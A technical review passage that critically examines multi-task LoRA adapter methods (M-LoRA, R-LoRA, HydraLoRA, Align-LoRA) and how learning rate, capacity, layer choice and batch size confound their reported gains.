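The results for different numbers of heads fit this explanation. On five tasks, M-LoRA averaged 74.14 with two heads, 74.62 with three, 75.45 with five and 75.37 with eight. Liu and colleagues suggest that five is best because each head then corresponds to a task. But every head contributes equally to every input, so it's hard to see how one could correspond to a particular task. A learning rate that rises to its best value and then slightly past it would give the same pattern.

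### The router and dropout test

Liu and colleagues varied the router and the dropout separately to see how each affected M-LoRA's scores. The scores are averages over the five training tasks on Qwen2.5-3B.

| | With router | Without router |
|---|---|---|
| Separate dropout for each head | 74.67 (R-LoRA) | 75.45 (M-LoRA) |
| No such dropout | 74.04 (HydraLoRA) | 73.82 |

Removing dropout from M-LoRA lowers its score by 1.63 points. Liu and colleagues compare this with a loss of 0.46 from removing the router, and conclude that dropout matters more than three times as much. The 0.46 is HydraLoRA's loss without its router in another of the paper's tables, where the bottom-right score is 73.58 instead of 73.82. In this table, the loss is 0.22. With dropout in place, removing the router raises the score by 0.78.

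The router helped slightly in one row and hurt in the other. The best version cannot use different heads for different tasks, which is evidence that a joint adapter doesn't need specialized heads, at least for these five tasks. The comparison doesn't include separate adapters for each task, so it can't rule out interference between the tasks.

The importance of dropout is less certain than the table suggests. R-LoRA and HydraLoRA also differ in their starting values, which mattered as much as dropout in the earlier ablation. The table seems to report single runs, so the smaller differences mean little. Undertraining probably doesn't explain why R-LoRA trails M-LoRA, since M-LoRA's lead grew to 1.23 points after three passes through the data instead of one.

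*ReMix* (2026) offers one reason routers may add so little. In mixtures of complete LoRA adapters, it finds that routing weights often become so uneven early in fine-tuning that effectively only one adapter per layer is in use. Different inputs might still use different adapters, but each input would get the capacity of only one.

### Pulling the tasks together

Align-LoRA takes the opposite approach to designs that keep tasks apart. It trains one plain adapter and adds a loss that makes $Ax$ look statistically similar for every task. In each batch it computes the mean and variance of each of the $r$ numbers in $Ax$, separately for each task, and treats the result as a Gaussian distribution $p_i$. The training loss is

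$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,p_j)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_j\,\|\,p_i)\Big],$$

with $\lambda=0.1$. If two tasks have the same variance $\sigma^2$ in some dimension and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, that dimension adds $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/2\sigma^2$. Means of 0 and 2 with a variance of 1 add 2, and equal means add nothing. Making $A$ smaller doesn't reduce the loss, because the means and the spread shrink together. $A$ has to respond to features that vary in much the same way in all the tasks.

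The method adds no parameters, and an operator can merge the adapter into the base model. In the eight-task test it beat plain LoRA by about 3.5 points on both models. On Qwen2.5-3B the average over three runs was 80.13, 1.1 points above R-LoRA's. (Liu and colleagues state the lead as 2.09 points, which doesn't match their own averages.)

The alignment loss acts partly as ordinary regularization. As a control, applying it only within each task, where it could not bring different tasks closer, raised the score on Qwen2.5-3B from 76.48 to 78.12, compared with 80.06 for alignment between tasks. Nearly half of the gain therefore does not come from aligning different tasks.

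The gain was also small on the most varied data, ten task groups that include translation, turning tables into text, and question answering. After training on them, Align-LoRA scored 50.09 on Big-Bench Hard with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 48.18 for a plain rank-9 adapter of equal size. Its lead over a slightly larger rank-10 adapter was 0.6 points, and 0.2 on the 14B model.

Liu and colleagues support the method with a bound on the average error on new examples from the trained tasks. With $M$ tasks, $n$ examples in total and probability at least $1-\delta$,

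$$R\ \le\ \frac1M\sum_i\hat R_i+\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{i<j}\Delta(\mathcal D_i,\mathcal D_j)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{M\log(M/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

The first term is the average training error, and $\Delta$ measures how much two tasks' representations differ. Alignment reduces $\Delta$ and so lowers the right-hand side, as long as the training error doesn't rise by more.

This support is weaker than it may seem. When the test examples come from the same tasks as the training examples, standard learning theory gives a similar bound without $\Delta$. Adding a positive $\Delta$ loosens the bound, and shrinking it only brings the bound back toward the standard one. Alignment might still help by making the adapter less able to fit noise, but the bound doesn't establish that. Liu and colleagues also call the support qualitative.

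### When alignment should fail

Alignment should hurt performance when similar inputs need different outputs. In the earlier example, one task needs +1 and the other −1, and the inputs differ only in a marker that is +0.1 or −0.1. A rank-1 adapter can solve both tasks if the output of $A$ depends on the marker. But the marker's average differs between the tasks, and Align-LoRA penalizes such differences. Perfect alignment would remove the marker's effect on the output of $A$, which would leave each task with a squared error of 1.

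In an extended version of their argument, Liu and colleagues add a compatibility cost, the lowest combined error that any predictor could reach for two tasks from the shared representation. Strong alignment can raise this error by removing information needed to tell the tasks apart. In their experiments, setting $\lambda$ too high lowered the scores.

In a full model the damage may be limited. The frozen weights still carry the marker to later layers, and individual examples can still differ when means and variances match. After training with $\lambda=0.1$, the tasks still formed distinct clusters in a t-SNE plot. But none of the tests uses tasks that require different answers to the same text, such as a summary and a billing code for one clinical note. Most of the eight trained tasks involve giving a short answer to a question, which favors sharing.

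### What happens when every method gets its own learning rate

Liu and colleagues trained every method with a learning rate of 0.0002. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured how much sharing one rate across methods can distort a comparison. They retested nine LoRA variants against plain LoRA, trying up to 16 learning rates for each, and varied the rank and batch size for some models and tasks.

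One variant, PiSSA, initializes the adapter from the strongest singular components of the pretrained weights. The table gives its accuracy on mathematics with Gemma-3-1B, at rank 128 and a batch size of 64.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12 | 13.67 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54 | 20.68 |
| 0.00063 | 20.46 | 19.11 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 |

PiSSA appears to be 3.1 points better at a learning rate of 0.0002 and 4.3 points worse at 0.0011. When each method uses its best rate, the difference is 0.2 points. The same happened with the other variants. On Qwen3-0.6B, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of one another, and the largest gap in any comparison across models, tasks and ranks was 2.15 points.

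The best learning rate differs between methods partly because the curvature of the loss differs. Where the loss curves sharply, a large step overshoots, so the best learning rate tends to fall as the largest curvature rises. On Qwen3-0.6B, the loss was about ten times as sharply curved at PiSSA's starting point as at plain LoRA's, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about a tenth of LoRA's. A design that sums several heads or rescales its experts may well have its own best learning rate too.

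Lee and colleagues also checked 64 earlier papers on LoRA variants. Of these, 46 tested fewer than three learning rates for the plain LoRA baseline. Only one paper varied the learning rate, batch size and rank.

These results bear on interference only indirectly, because none of the nine variants has a router or several experts, and most of the training sets cover one domain. The exception is a commonsense set of 15,000 examples pooled from eight kinds of questions, on which all ten methods peaked near 37 percent with Gemma-3-1B. Lee and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for every variant. LoRA-One, for example, had a reported lead of about 2 percent even after careful tuning.

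*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a second large re-evaluation, reached a similar result after more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on mathematics at the lowest learning rate, one variant beat plain LoRA by 11 points. With the rate tuned, the best variant scored 75.59 and plain LoRA 75.51. The survey also covers mixtures of LoRA experts, and it found that LoRAMoE took nearly eight times as long to train as plain LoRA. But the adapters were trained on mathematics or code alone, so these scores are weak evidence about mixed data.

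Both studies show that the learning rate alone can produce a three-point gap. Align-LoRA's lead over plain LoRA is about that size, and R-LoRA's is smaller. These leads may be real, but repeated runs at one learning rate can't confirm that.

### Capacity, layers and batch size

A fair baseline also needs enough capacity, the right layers and a suitable batch size. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, 2025) compared full fine-tuning with plain LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, with the learning rate tuned for every setting. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning and changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. Researchers who raise a plain adapter's rank to match another method's parameter count can therefore start from the same learning rate, as long as they keep the usual $\alpha/r$ scaling.

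High-rank LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on instruction and reasoning data. Low-rank adapters learned equally well at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines interpret this as the adapter running out of capacity. We can roughly estimate when that should happen from their figures, which are that a network can store about two bits per parameter and a dataset holds at most about one bit per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-1 adapter on all layers has about 3 million parameters, so a rank-8 adapter has about 24 million and could store about 48 million bits. Five domains with 10,000 examples of 300 tokens each total 15 million tokens, or at most about 15 million bits, which should fit easily.

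The estimate is crude, because the two-bit figure comes from very long training on artificial data, and learning may slow before an adapter is full. But it suggests that many joint adapters have enough capacity for all their tasks. The rank-8 adapter in the HydraLoRA comparison is a likely exception. It changed only the query and value matrices of LLaMA2-7B, so it had only 4 million parameters, which may be why raising the rank to 30 helped so much.

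The choice of layers can matter more than the number of parameters. Thinking Machines found that a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward layers, although both had about 250 million parameters. Adapting the attention matrices as well as the feed-forward layers brought no further gain. HydraLoRA and the rank-30 adapter that tied with it were both applied to the attention matrices, so a plain adapter of the same size on the feed-forward layers might have done better than either.

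Large batches also hurt LoRA's performance. On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and a higher rank didn't help. Lee and colleagues found that the best scores of plain LoRA and PiSSA declined from a batch size of 256 upward, even with a tuned learning rate. Researchers training on mixed data often build each batch from a fixed number of examples per task, and 32 examples from each of eight tasks make a batch of 256. A joint adapter trained this way could score lower than separate adapters trained on batches of 32 even if its tasks didn't interfere.
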